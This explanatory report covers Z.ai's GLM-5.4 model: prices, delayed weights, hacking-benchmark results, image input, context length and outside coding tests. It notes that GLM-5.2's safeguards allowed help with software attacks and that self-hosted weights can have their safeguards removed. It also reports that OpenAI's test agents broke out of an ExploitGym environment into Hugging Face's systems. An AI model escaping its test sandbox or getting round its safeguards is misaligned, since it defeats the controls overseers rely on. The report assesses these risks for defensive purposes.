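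Z.ai's rules restrict the Coding Plan to supported tools, but Willison found that the plan and the regular API used the same address, and that his subscription key gave him direct access to GLM-5.4 there. Anyone who bought a subscription could therefore send the model prompts from their own software before the security assessment was over.

### The API launch and the cost of a long session

On 2 December, Z.ai opened the API at the same prices as GLM-5.3. In August, that model had cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, about 40% more than GLM-5 in February. Keeping the price flat means Z.ai either earns less per token or has found ways to run the model more cheaply.

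At least two other companies offered GLM-5.4 on their clouds that day. ByteDance offered it on Volcano Ark, 第一财经 reported, and the French AI company Mistral sells it alongside its own Mistral Large 4. Mistral hosts GLM-5.4 in the European Union and promises not to retain customers' data, which may matter to companies hesitant to send their code to China. Mistral's page incorrectly lists "750B Active Parameters". The model has 750 billion parameters in total, of which about 40 billion are active.

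Mistral charges the same $1.40 and $4.40, and $0.14 per million tokens of cached input. The cached-input price matters most in a long session, because a programming agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step.

Suppose an agent starts with 50,000 tokens of instructions and code, and calls the model 200 times. On each call the model writes 1,000 tokens, and the agent adds 500 tokens of test results or file contents. The conversation grows by 1,500 tokens per call and reaches 350,000. Over the whole session the model receives about 39.9 million tokens of input, of which only 350,000 are new.

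| | Tokens | Cost on Mistral Cloud | Cost at Z.ai's August prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.35 million | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| Cached input | 39.5 million | $5.53 | $10.27 |
| Output | 0.2 million | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| Total | | $6.90 | $11.64 |

The difference comes from the price of cached input, which was $0.26 at Z.ai in August and may have fallen since. Without a cache, the session would cost about $57. Output accounts for less than a seventh of the bill on either service.

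This also shows why the bill can rise even if the price per token stays the same. Z.ai considers overlong reasoning GLM-5.4's main weakness. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens per call instead of 1,000, and the agent kept them in the conversation, the session would cost about $14.70 on Mistral Cloud and $24.20 at Z.ai's August prices, slightly more than double the cost with the shorter output.

If GLM-5.4 has the same Coding Plan rates as GLM-5.3, the original session would use about 7,400 credits at peak times and 3,700 at other times. With the 50% bonus, a Lite subscriber could run two such sessions a week at peak times or four off-peak. Even an off-peak session would exceed the five-hour limit of 3,000 credits, so the agent would have to stop partway through and wait. Four sessions a week come to about 17 a month, which would cost roughly $120 on Mistral Cloud, compared with $18 for the plan.

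### GLM-5.3 and its hacking ability

Z.ai had already delayed one model's weights on safety grounds. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the weights would follow in two weeks. The model card for *GLM-5.3* says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during post-training. It reports these results from Z.ai's own tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
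|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on hardened software) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 attack tasks, six-hour limit adjusted for speed) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |

GLM-5.3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym is about 14 of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's growing ability to exploit flaws is a bigger concern, because a person who finds a flaw can report it rather than misuse it, but a working attack has fewer innocent uses.

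The model card calls the ability "emergent", which is only partly right. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI reports that the model went beyond this intended skill and also became much better at exploiting the flaws.

By the launch, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981, according to baeke.info (2026). Z.ai had published details of only 53, and the other 2,383 were under embargo. An embargo normally gives maintainers time to fix the software, and a two-week delay was short by comparison. If many of those flaws were still unfixed when the weights came out, attackers could use the same model to look for them.

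Z.ai published the weights, though probably not exactly on the promised date of 28 August. Anyone can now download them, and the Italian site Noze points out that compressed versions run on hardware an ordinary laboratory can afford. Hugging Face has counted over 410,000 downloads in a month. The license is stricter than GLM-5's. It has a condition only for companies above a $10 billion threshold, which involves a review whose scope Z.ai decides.

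A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

### The security assessment and the "safety hardening"

With GLM-5.4, Z.ai was more cautious:

| Access | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.4 |
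|---|---|---|
| Coding Plan | 14 August | 23 November |
| Public API | 14 August | 2 December |
| Weights | Promised within two weeks, since published | Promised without a date |

Z.ai has not publicly explained what the security assessment covered or what must happen before it considers the weights hardened. GLM-5.4 may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, since it computes more per token and has had further training, but Z.ai does not appear to have published a safety report or any hacking scores for it.

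Delaying the API was sensible because API customers can build a model into products with many users of their own and run as many copies at once as they can pay for. A Coding Plan account has a weekly cap, which limits how much damage it can do before someone notices. Even with the bonus, a Lite subscriber gets at most about 6 million tokens of output a week at peak rates. Problems found in the first nine days would also have been easier to fix because other companies did not yet depend on the model.

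GLM-5.3 is the best guide to what the hardening might involve. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, others that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches it to reject malicious tasks. It also let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments. Screening and monitoring can protect an API because every request passes through the provider's servers, but they don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own computer. The effects of the safety training remain in the downloaded weights, though users can undo them by training the model further.

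Earlier tests of GLM-5.2 give little reassurance about the training either. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into ignoring its safeguards than other Chinese open-weights models. But CAISI (2026) adds that users who host an open-weights model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts.

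Hardening could mean something more durable, such as removing knowledge of attacks from the model itself, but Z.ai hasn't said so. If it only means more refusal training, it will deter casual misuse but have little effect on a skilled attacker.

The weights do not seem to be public yet. Mistral describes the outside models on its cloud as open-weight, but its page for GLM-5.4 has no license or download, and Z.ai's latest known statement is still its promise from 23 November. Mistral also says it serves the model itself on European infrastructure. If so, Z.ai has already given at least one foreign company a copy of the weights.

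### Is the delay worth it?

The best argument for waiting to release the weights is that Z.ai can't take them back. A company that finds a dangerous weakness in an API can block the requests or shut down the service. As Z.ai acknowledged about GLM-5.3, once people have downloaded a model, the company can't control how they change or use it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made the same point about GLM-5.2 in June.

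OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page in August when he warned that open-weights models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because OpenAI sells competing models, but the danger is real. That same month, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

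Defenders need capable models too, and they can't always get help from closed ones. During the summer, OpenAI's test agents broke out of an ExploitGym environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. A long delay would leave such defenders with an older model while attackers used whatever they could get.

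Some evidence suggests that open weights are less of a threat than Brockman implies. In July, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. These results don't offer the same reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, about halfway between Kimi K3's 32.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

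Delaying the release of the weights also benefits Z.ai commercially. Until the weights are public, rival clouds need Z.ai's agreement to offer GLM-5.4, and companies can't run it on their own computers. Z.ai hasn't sufficiently explained a delay that also earns it money, though safety may well be the real reason.

On balance, a short delay is easy to justify for a model at least as capable as GLM-5.3, provided someone uses the time well. Fixing the flaws Z.ai has already found would reduce the harm even if attackers later removed every safeguard. Z.ai could tie the release to that work by publishing how many of the embargoed flaws now have fixes. It could also publish GLM-5.4's results on the three hacking tests it used in August, so outsiders could judge whether a few weeks are enough.

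### A much larger model

On the day GLM-5.4 came out, Z.ai said a significantly larger model would follow soon, presumably the three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5. 中财网's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026) summarizes a note in which analysts praise the loop for making Z.ai less dependent on adding parameters. But Z.ai evidently wants more parameters as well as the loop, since GLM-5.5 would have four times as many as GLM-5.4.

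A model of that size would need three terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has about 1.1 terabytes, which is enough for GLM-5.4 but not for a model four times as large. Mainly cloud providers, large companies and governments could then use the open weights directly. That would keep some casual attackers from running the model themselves, though compressed versions would make this easier, as they did for GLM-5.3.

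The larger model would also need more of the computing power that Z.ai already rations on weekday afternoons. How much more depends on how many of its parameters are active, which Z.ai has not announced. If the model keeps GLM-5.4's ratio of active to total parameters, each token will take about four times as much computation, and it will be much harder for Z.ai to keep prices at $1.40 and $4.40.

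## Image input and the million-token context window

GLM-5.4 accepts images, while the four earlier full-size models in the GLM-5 series took only text. The million-token context window dates from GLM-5.2, but launch reports such as TechNode's mention the two features together, which can make both seem new.

### Z.ai's earlier vision models

GLM-5.4 is Z.ai's first flagship model to accept images, but the company had released other vision models before it. GLM-4.5V, from August 2025, could interpret images, video and documents and operate software by looking at the screen, according to SiliconFlow's *GLM-4.5V*. Z.ai's documentation for a later model, *GLM-5V-Turbo*, describes it as the company's first multimodal model for coding. Faisal's claim that GLM-5.4 "adds vision to the GLM line for the first time" is therefore wrong by more than a year.

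| Model | Input besides text | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | Images, video | 66,000 |
| GLM-4.6V | Images, video | 128,000 |
| GLM-5 | None | 200,000 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Images, video | 200,000 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | None | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Images, video | 1 million |
| GLM-5.4 | Images, and video on some services | 1 million |

Until November, Z.ai's customers had to choose between its strongest programming model and one that accepted images. GLM-5.3-Flash came closest to offering both, but it has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the flagship.

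The price list *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* says GLM-5.4 has "native vision capabilities". That is fair if "native" means that the model processes images itself instead of relying on another model's descriptions. But GLM-5.4 can't have trained on images from the start, as GLM-5.3-Flash did, because Z.ai built it on the GLM-5 base model, which trained on text and code. Z.ai must have added the image training later, perhaps in the same continued training that introduced the loop. It had similarly built GLM-4.5V on a text model, GLM-4.5-Air.

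### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on lists of numbers, so a second network, the encoder, turns the image into such lists. In a typical design, it first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A screenshot of 1,960 by 1,120 pixels, roughly the resolution of an ordinary monitor, gives 140 × 80 = 11,200 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each patch starts as a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

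The encoder is usually a small transformer that combines information across patches, so a patch containing half a letter can draw on the patch containing the other half. Many encoders then merge each square of four patches into one, which leaves 2,800 in this example. Finally, a learned matrix converts each merged patch into a vector the length of the language model's hidden state, which is 6,144 numbers in GLM-5. These vectors are placed among the text tokens, and the language model's layers process both in the same way. In the prompt "make this button larger", the token "button" can attend to the part of the image that shows the button.

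At these sizes, a screenshot takes up as much of the context window as 280 lines of code and costs about 0.4 cents at Z.ai's price for new input.

Z.ai does not appear to have published the size of GLM-5.4's encoder, its patch size, the largest image it accepts or the number of tokens an image uses. It has disclosed slightly more about GLM-5.3-Flash, which was trained on 30 trillion tokens of mixed material and runs its encoder on separate servers from the language model. The model card for *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the weights under the MIT license, so anyone can inspect that encoder. GLM-5.4 may use the same encoder with a new final table, but Z.ai hasn't confirmed this.

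It is also unclear whether the loop helps with images, because all five tests in the 30-billion-parameter experiment used text. The shared cache could even handle screenshots poorly, because its window for the second pass is only 128 tokens. In the example, each row of the screenshot has 70 tokens, so the window covers less than two of the 40 rows. For a token at the bottom of the screen, information about the menu at the top would come mainly from the first pass.

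### Video

TMTPost reports that Z.ai officially supports video input, and *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed*, which takes its data from OpenRouter, also lists video, but Mistral lists only images for the version on its own cloud. The most likely explanation is that the model accepts video and Mistral has not enabled it.

Video uses up the context window quickly. If an encoder treated each frame as a separate screenshot, one minute at two frames per second would take 120 × 2,800 = 336,000 tokens, a third of the window. Halving the width and height of each frame would cut this to 84,000 tokens, but small text would become harder to read. Developers can also merge neighboring frames, which differ little in most recordings.

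### What image input is useful for

Mistral suggests giving GLM-5.4 screenshots of an interface to rebuild, or architecture diagrams. These diagrams show the parts of a software system as boxes and the connections between them as arrows. A screenshot doesn't show what happens when the user clicks a button or narrows the window, so the model has to guess. If the model misreads an arrow in a diagram, it could write a program that runs but sends data the wrong way. Mistral gives no test results for either use.

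Image input may be more valuable for checking the model's own work. A programming agent that reads only text can respond to error messages, but a button that covers a heading doesn't produce one. When TMTPost asked the text-only GLM-5.3 for a 3D gym, the picture flickered, and the model didn't detect or fix the problem. In another of its scenes, a waterfall flowed backwards. Image input could have revealed these faults only if the model had received several screenshots in a row or a video.

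GLM-5.4 can take screenshots of its results and correct them, according to ITBear's *智谱GLM-5.4上手* (2026). In one example, a user asked for a video about the pelican test, an informal benchmark in which models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GLM-5.4 wrote the script and produced the voice-over, editing and music. The only flaw ITBear mentions was in a shot of a ranking, which the model's reply noted. This is an anecdote about one successful attempt, and the article seems to be a rewrite of a test by 快科技, a Chinese technology site, though ITBear gives its source only as "the internet".

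ITBear also describes a quality inspector at the construction site of Z.ai's new building who used GLM-5.4 to build a safety system, despite never having programmed before. The system checks the site's cameras every half hour and sends someone to look when it finds a hazard. If GLM-5.4 examined the pictures, a day's 48 pictures from one camera would cost about 19 cents. But the article doesn't specify which model examines them or how many hazards the system misses. A missed hazard is much more serious than an ugly web page, so the system would need a proper test before anyone relied on it.

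Mechanical design is another use. 星海情报局's *AI用上“聚能环”，一节更比六节强？* (2026), in which the model recreates a famous Chinese scroll painting as a moving scene, also covers a robot arm and FreeCAD, a free program for designing mechanical parts. FreeCAD runs Python scripts, so a model can design a part by writing code, look at a picture of the result and revise the code.

Looking at the picture would reveal a forearm that isn't attached to its elbow, but not every mistake that matters in a real machine. If a 500-millimeter arm fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers half a millimeter, so a hole 0.2 millimeters too narrow for its bolt looks fine. The script has to check such dimensions numerically.

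Repeated checking also fills the context window. An agent that takes a screenshot after each of 100 changes adds 280,000 tokens, more than GLM-5's entire window. A large window is therefore more useful to a model that accepts images than to one that takes only code.

### Copying a website from a screen recording

TMTPost ran the most direct outside test of GLM-5.4's vision so far. The tester recorded a video while scrolling down the home page of the AI company xAI from top to bottom, then asked the model to recreate the page from the video. Because GLM-5.3 can't take images, the tester used GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

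GLM-5.4 produced a page with all the elements in place. TMTPost complains that the model needlessly rebuilt things that already existed and took long enough for the tester to have a meal and sleep.

This is a good result for a model whose predecessor could not have attempted the task. A recording is harder to work from than one screenshot, because the model has to combine many overlapping views into a single page without building the same section twice. But the tester tried only one page, once, and judged the result by eye. The page is also public, so the model may have seen its text or code in training.

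A more informative test would use unpublished pages. Testers could record a video of each page, have the model rebuild the page from it, and measure how far each element is from its original position. They could also give the model only a few still images of the same page to see how much the video helped, since even a perfect copy could have come from a handful of frames.

### How much code fits

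Mistral lists GLM-5.4's limits as up to a million tokens of context and up to 128,000 tokens of output. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* lists a maximum output of 943,718 tokens, which looks like an automatically calculated placeholder because it is 90% of the 1,048,576-token window. Alibaba Cloud lists a precise output limit of 131,072 tokens for GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4's is probably the same.

At ten tokens a line, the window holds about 105,000 lines of code. If a user reserves the full 131,072 tokens for the answer, 917,504 remain for input, or about 92,000 lines. That is enough for many commercial applications, but the Linux kernel, with around 40 million lines, would fill the window about 380 times. For a project of that size, an agent still has to search for the relevant files.

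The output limit is much lower, at about 13,000 lines, and the model's reasoning normally counts towards it. GLM-5.4 could read a project of 60,000 lines at once, but it would need at least five replies to rewrite it in full. Programming agents avoid this by changing a few lines at a time.

### Accepting a million tokens and using them well

A model can accept a long text and still overlook most of it, partly because of how attention divides its weight among tokens. Suppose one earlier token matters and scores 10, while all the others score 0. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is about 22,000 for the important token and 1 for each of the others. The important token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million, because the small weights of the others add up.

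GLM-5.4's sparse attention reduces this problem by keeping only 2,048 tokens. If the important token is among them, it gets 91% of the weight, however long the text is. But the indexer has to pick that token out of a million. This should be fairly reliable for a question that depends on one distinctive sentence, but less so for a request to list every place where a program handles a certain error, because the relevant code may take up far more than 2,048 tokens.

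Training is another limit. Few natural texts run to a million tokens, and even fewer have an ending that depends on a detail near the beginning. If Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from the original GLM-5 base model, it had to extend the window beyond 200,000 tokens again, as well as add the loop and image input. GLM-5.2's ability to use long texts may therefore not have fully carried over.

### Test results for long texts

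Z.ai calls the context window of GLM-5.2 "solid" in its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, and "truly usable" in its documentation, *GLM-5.2*, where it also says it tested the model on whole software projects. This is encouraging, but neither description quantifies how accuracy changes with length.

The best outside figure is the 71% that Artificial Analysis measured for GLM-5.2 on the multi-document test AA-LCR, a respectable score on hard questions. But the documents for each question fill only about a tenth of the million-token window. They would also fit in GLM-5's window, which Google Cloud's page lists as 200,000 tokens, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles longer inputs.

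GLM-5.4 seems to have no published results near a million tokens, or even an AA-LCR score. The 7.3-point gain on AA-LCR in Z.ai's experiment came from the small looped model. This suggests that looping doesn't harm the use of long texts at 100,000 tokens and may improve it, but problems with the shared cache or the reused token selection would be more likely to appear at a million tokens.

Someone could test this by taking 100 questions of the AA-LCR type and surrounding the documents with unrelated material, so that each prompt came to 100,000, then 300,000, then 900,000 tokens. The questions and the evidence would stay the same, so any fall in the score would come from the length. The input would total 130 million tokens, which costs $182 at Z.ai's price.

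## How well GLM-5.4 codes, and how long it takes

GLM-5.4 seems to have no independent benchmark scores yet, although anyone has been able to test it through the public API since 2 December. IT之家's report on the API launch mentions stronger performance but gives no results. Z.ai has published one figure for the flagship, a comparison with GLM-5.3. The other evidence comes from journalists and programmers who each gave the model a few tasks. Some liked what it produced, but they often had to wait hours for it.

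### What "Generalized Coding" means

Z.ai presents GLM-5.4 as the start of "Generalized Coding", which Faisal explains as using code for tasks well beyond writing software. 第一财经 lists video production, game development, 3D modelling and mechanical design. In each case the model writes a program that produces the video, game or machine part when run.

A video is easier to correct when a program draws its frames. An ordinary video generator produces the pixels directly, so a user who wants to correct one number in a chart has to generate the shot again, and other things in it may change too. If a program draws the frames, the number is a value in the code, and the user can replace it and run the program again to get the same video with the right number. But the model has to describe everything in code, which suits charts, buildings and machine parts better than human faces.

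For the launch, Z.ai showed a music video that the model narrated, a robot arm with six joints, a complete game and an interactive 3D scene. Maier points out that the company selected these examples, so they show what the model can do on a good run but not how often it succeeds.

Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in five. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10 = 89%, so a company that shows the best of ten attempts will usually have something impressive, even though a customer who tries once will usually be disappointed. Z.ai may have needed only one attempt for each of its videos, but it has not said how many it made.

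### Z.ai's comparison with GLM-5.3

The comparison appears as a chart in Z.ai's developer documentation. According to Maier, GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the comparisons with GLM-5.3, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Excluding ties, it won 69% (51.1 / (51.1 + 23.1)).

Many AI leaderboards use Elo, the rating system from chess, which counts a tie as half a win. By that rule GLM-5.4 scored 51.1 + 25.7/2, or about 64%, and the gap between the two models is:

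400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) = 100 points

Without the ties the gap would be 138 points, so the figure depends a good deal on how a leaderboard treats them.

Z.ai did not give the sample size. If it rounded the percentages in the usual way, the smallest number of comparisons that fits all three is 268, with 137 wins, 69 ties and 62 losses. The effective sample could be smaller. If Z.ai compared several pairs of answers on each of 50 tasks, the comparisons would not be independent, and the uncertainty would be closer to that of a sample of 50. The next table shows how the 95% interval narrows as the sample grows.

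| Independent comparisons | Score, counting ties as half | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53–75% | 19–194 |
| 100 | 56–72% | 42–164 |
| 268 | 59–69% | 64–138 |
| 1,000 | 61–67% | 81–119 |

GLM-5.4 leads in every row, so its lead is probably not due to chance, but the size of that lead is much less certain.

Z.ai also didn't name the tasks or the judges behind the chart, and a larger sample would not fix that. Someone looking at a finished 3D scene may reward rich scenery, while a programmer who has to maintain the code may prefer a simpler version. If an AI model did the judging, it may have favored longer answers, as such judges often do. The chart also doesn't show how long the models took. A user who switches from GLM-5.3 can expect a worse result on almost one task in four, and may wait longer for it.

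### Benchmarks that would say more

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 without any scores, though it used to publish them with its models. TMTPost found this odd, since GLM-5.3 had come with Terminal-Bench results on its first day.

A score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, where GLM-5.3 scored 32, would fill part of the gap. Artificial Analysis bases a quarter of the index on coding, with 10% for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 15% for FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin.

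FrontierCode would be an especially good test of GLM-5.4, because a model that adds things nobody asked for would do badly on it, and TMTPost's tester complained that GLM-5.4 does this. The benchmark's 132 tasks come from real open-source projects, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Code has to run, and it also has to be a change the project's maintainers would accept, which includes fitting the style of the existing code and leaving unrelated parts alone. A change that fails any essential check gets zero.

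Scores on FrontierCode are still low. The best result among models with published weights is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 28%, so GLM-5.3 scored no higher than that. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. With 132 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so the order of these three models could easily be due to chance. To show that it had improved on GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 would need a clear lead or several attempts at each task.

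### What outside testers thought of the results

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ran the smallest test, his usual request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures as text. He was unimpressed by GLM-5.4's drawing at maximum effort. The pelican was recognizable, but the bicycle had an odd bar at the front and didn't look as if it could steer. GLM-5.3's drawings seemed similar in quality. One kind of drawing is weak evidence about programming in general, but there was no sign here of the large improvement that Z.ai's comparison with much bigger models would suggest.

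TMTPost's tester gave the same prompts to GLM-5.4, GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. One prompt asked for an interactive 3D gym with sensible zones for cardio, strength training, free weights and rest. GLM-5.4's gym had the most equipment and clearly separated zones. GLM-5.3 put a yoga area with loose balls between two strength-training areas, which would be dangerous in a real gym. GPT-6.2 Sol's gym had the fewest machines, but the scene moved smoothly, the colors matched, and the model added a web page explaining the design. GPT-6.2 Sol took ten minutes, less than either GLM model.

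For the second task, the models had to recreate the Hanging Gardens of Babylon as realistically and elaborately as possible. TMTPost considered GLM-5.4's version the most complete, with terraces, waterfalls, a canal and a surrounding city. The tester first thought its deep blue glazed walls were a mistake, then found that Babylon's Ishtar Gate had such tiles. Nobody can check the rest for accuracy, because archaeologists have never found the gardens. GLM-5.4 took over two hours, while GPT-6.2 Sol finished in less than 20 minutes. Overall, the tester was disappointed with GLM-5.4.

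The most detailed outside test is Leiphone's *实测GLM-5.4* (2026), from a Chinese technology site. Its testers compared GLM-5.4 in Z.ai's programming environment, ZCode, with GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. They set three tasks about APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, and asked for changes after the first result:

| Task | Requested change |
|---|---|
| A 3D exhibition hall based on a photo of Shenzhen's Civic Center | Double one exhibition area and keep the rest of the layout |
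| A 12-turn browser game about running an export business | Close the Vancouver route for two turns without losing goods in transit or old saved games |
| A 60-second video explaining digital trade | A further round of revision |

The second round makes this a better test than most. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing work, and a model can produce an attractive first version that breaks when someone modifies it.

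The testers preferred GLM-5.4's work on all three. Its game showed the map, orders and stock on one screen, so a player could compare deadlines, supplies and shipping costs without scrolling, which GPT-6.2 Astra's longer version required. GLM-5.4 also surrounded its exhibition hall with a city that lit up at night, while GPT-6.2 Astra showed a tidy model of the building next to an index of the exhibits.

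These are mostly judgments of taste. The two videos were equal on the requirements that anyone can check, since both ran for exactly 60 seconds at the same resolution and correctly showed a process shrinking from five days to four. Leiphone found GPT-6.2 Astra's large headings and simple charts easier to read. Each task had only one session, so another attempt could have changed the verdict. Still, three wins against one of the strongest public models are a good result for GLM-5.4, and better than its lead over GLM-5.3 suggested.

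### Where the hours go

A programming agent calls the model once for each step, such as editing a file or running a test, so the total time depends on how many calls it makes and how long each one takes.

According to Maier, GLM-5.4 at maximum effort took about four times as long as a competing model to finish a set of early coding tests that TechRepublic reported. That ratio alone doesn't show whether GLM-5.4 made more requests or took longer on each one.

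In Leiphone's test, GLM-5.4 made more requests, and each took longer. The first three rows below are Leiphone's figures for the trade game, and the others are calculated from them.

| | GLM-5.4 in ZCode | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 183 | 39 |
| Output tokens | 516,000 | 26,000 |
| Running time | 385 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| Output tokens per request | 2,820 | 667 |
| Time per request | 126 seconds | 32 seconds |
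| Output tokens per second | 22 | 21 |

GLM-5.4 took more than six hours on each of the three tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 21 to 26 minutes. The two systems produced tokens at almost the same overall rate, but GLM-5.4 took nearly 19 times as long because it wrote about 20 times as many tokens, 1.48 million against 76,000. It made 4.7 times as many requests and wrote 4.2 times as many tokens per request. The systems used different tools, which may account for some of the extra requests, because one tool might let a model edit five files in a single request while another requires a separate request for each file.

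The rate of 22 tokens per second is far below the speeds Z.ai advertises, which are up to 200 at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load. Z.ai attributes the advertised speeds partly to fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and fusing several into one saves the time spent writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

Both figures could be right, because the 385 minutes may include time for reading input and running the game's code. At 75 tokens per second, writing 516,000 tokens would take 115 minutes. The other four and a half hours must have been spent on other work, on waiting for Z.ai's servers, or on generating text more slowly than advertised. TMTPost suspected that Z.ai was limiting the new model's speed because it was short of computing power.

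Even at 200 tokens per second, GLM-5.4 would take 43 minutes just to generate its text, twice as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's entire session. Z.ai can make the model much faster by improving its servers, but to match Astra it also has to make the model write less.

### Marathon thinking

Z.ai acknowledges the problem. It describes long stretches in which the model reflects on its work and corrects itself, which it calls "marathon thinking". The company says this improves accuracy, but does not seem to have published by how much.

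The benefit would shrink because each review leaves fewer errors for the next one to fix. Suppose a first draft is right 80% of the time, and each review fixes a quarter of the remaining errors. The first review raises the success rate to 85%, a gain of five points. The tenth adds only 0.4 points but takes just as long. Training that rewards correct results and doesn't penalize length would encourage the model to do all ten, though a user would probably prefer it to stop after two or three.

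Some of GLM-5.4's long reasoning goes into additions the prompt didn't ask for, rather than into checking. The model reasoned for more than ten minutes before it started on TMTPost's gym, and the tester found that much of this went into trees and roads outside the building. In a commercial project, such additions would do more harm than the delay, because someone has to maintain the extra code.

The loop is probably not the main cause, since Z.ai's models were producing longer output before they had one. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 26,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.1 and 43,000 for GLM-5.2, which was more than the leading open-weights models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, GLM-5.3 used 170 million tokens on the whole index, against a median of 72 million for comparable models. It cost $0.68 per task, almost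 50% more than the roughly $0.46 for GLM-5.2, although the price per token was the same. The index had changed slightly in between, but the increase fits the trend.

All three of those models run each layer once, and in Z.ai's 30-billion-parameter experiment the looped model wrote less than the ordinary one. Post-training is a more likely cause than the loop, because Z.ai has trained each version to keep working on harder and longer tasks. The loop may well save GLM-5.4 some tokens, but in long programming sessions the saving is too small to offset the model's tendency to write a lot. Nobody has published GLM-5.3's times on the tasks that took GLM-5.4 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the newer model is slower or about as slow.

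### Choosing an effort level

Users can shorten the reasoning by choosing low or high effort instead of max. Aleinikov reports that Claude Code and Codex run GLM-5.4 at max by default. Summarizing other developers' experiences, he describes the model at max as thorough on subtle bugs, machine parts and interfaces, but slow on trivial requests, some of which time out before the model replies.

GLM-5.4's effort setting only affects how many tokens the model writes before it answers. The model runs its 28 middle layers twice for every token at every effort level, so Aleinikov's term for the default, "max-effort looping", could be misleading. At 75 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 13 seconds and 30,000 take almost seven minutes.

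Max effort is a poor default for small edits such as renaming a variable or changing the color of a button. It makes more sense for a bug that a programmer has already failed to find. Willison's pelican drawings at all three levels are the only side-by-side results published so far, and since a drawing has no right answer, they can't show how much accuracy a user loses at low effort. Running a few dozen programming tasks with automatic tests at each level, and recording the success rate and the time, would measure that loss. If high effort solved nearly as many tasks as max in a third of the time, much of the complaint about GLM-5.4's speed would be due to a badly chosen default.

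### When the wait is worthwhile

A slow model can still save its user time if it succeeds more often, but its total running time may be much longer. If a fast model takes 20 minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, repeating the task until it succeeds takes an average of 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33 minutes. A slow model that takes six hours per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs an average of 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 hours.

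If the user needs half an hour to check each attempt, a good result takes 50 minutes of checking with the fast model and 37.5 with the slow one. Saving those 12.5 minutes might be worthwhile if the slow model can run overnight unsupervised. But Leiphone's testers found that they spent extra time waiting for and supervising GLM-5.4's long sessions, and 15 minutes of that would cancel the saving.
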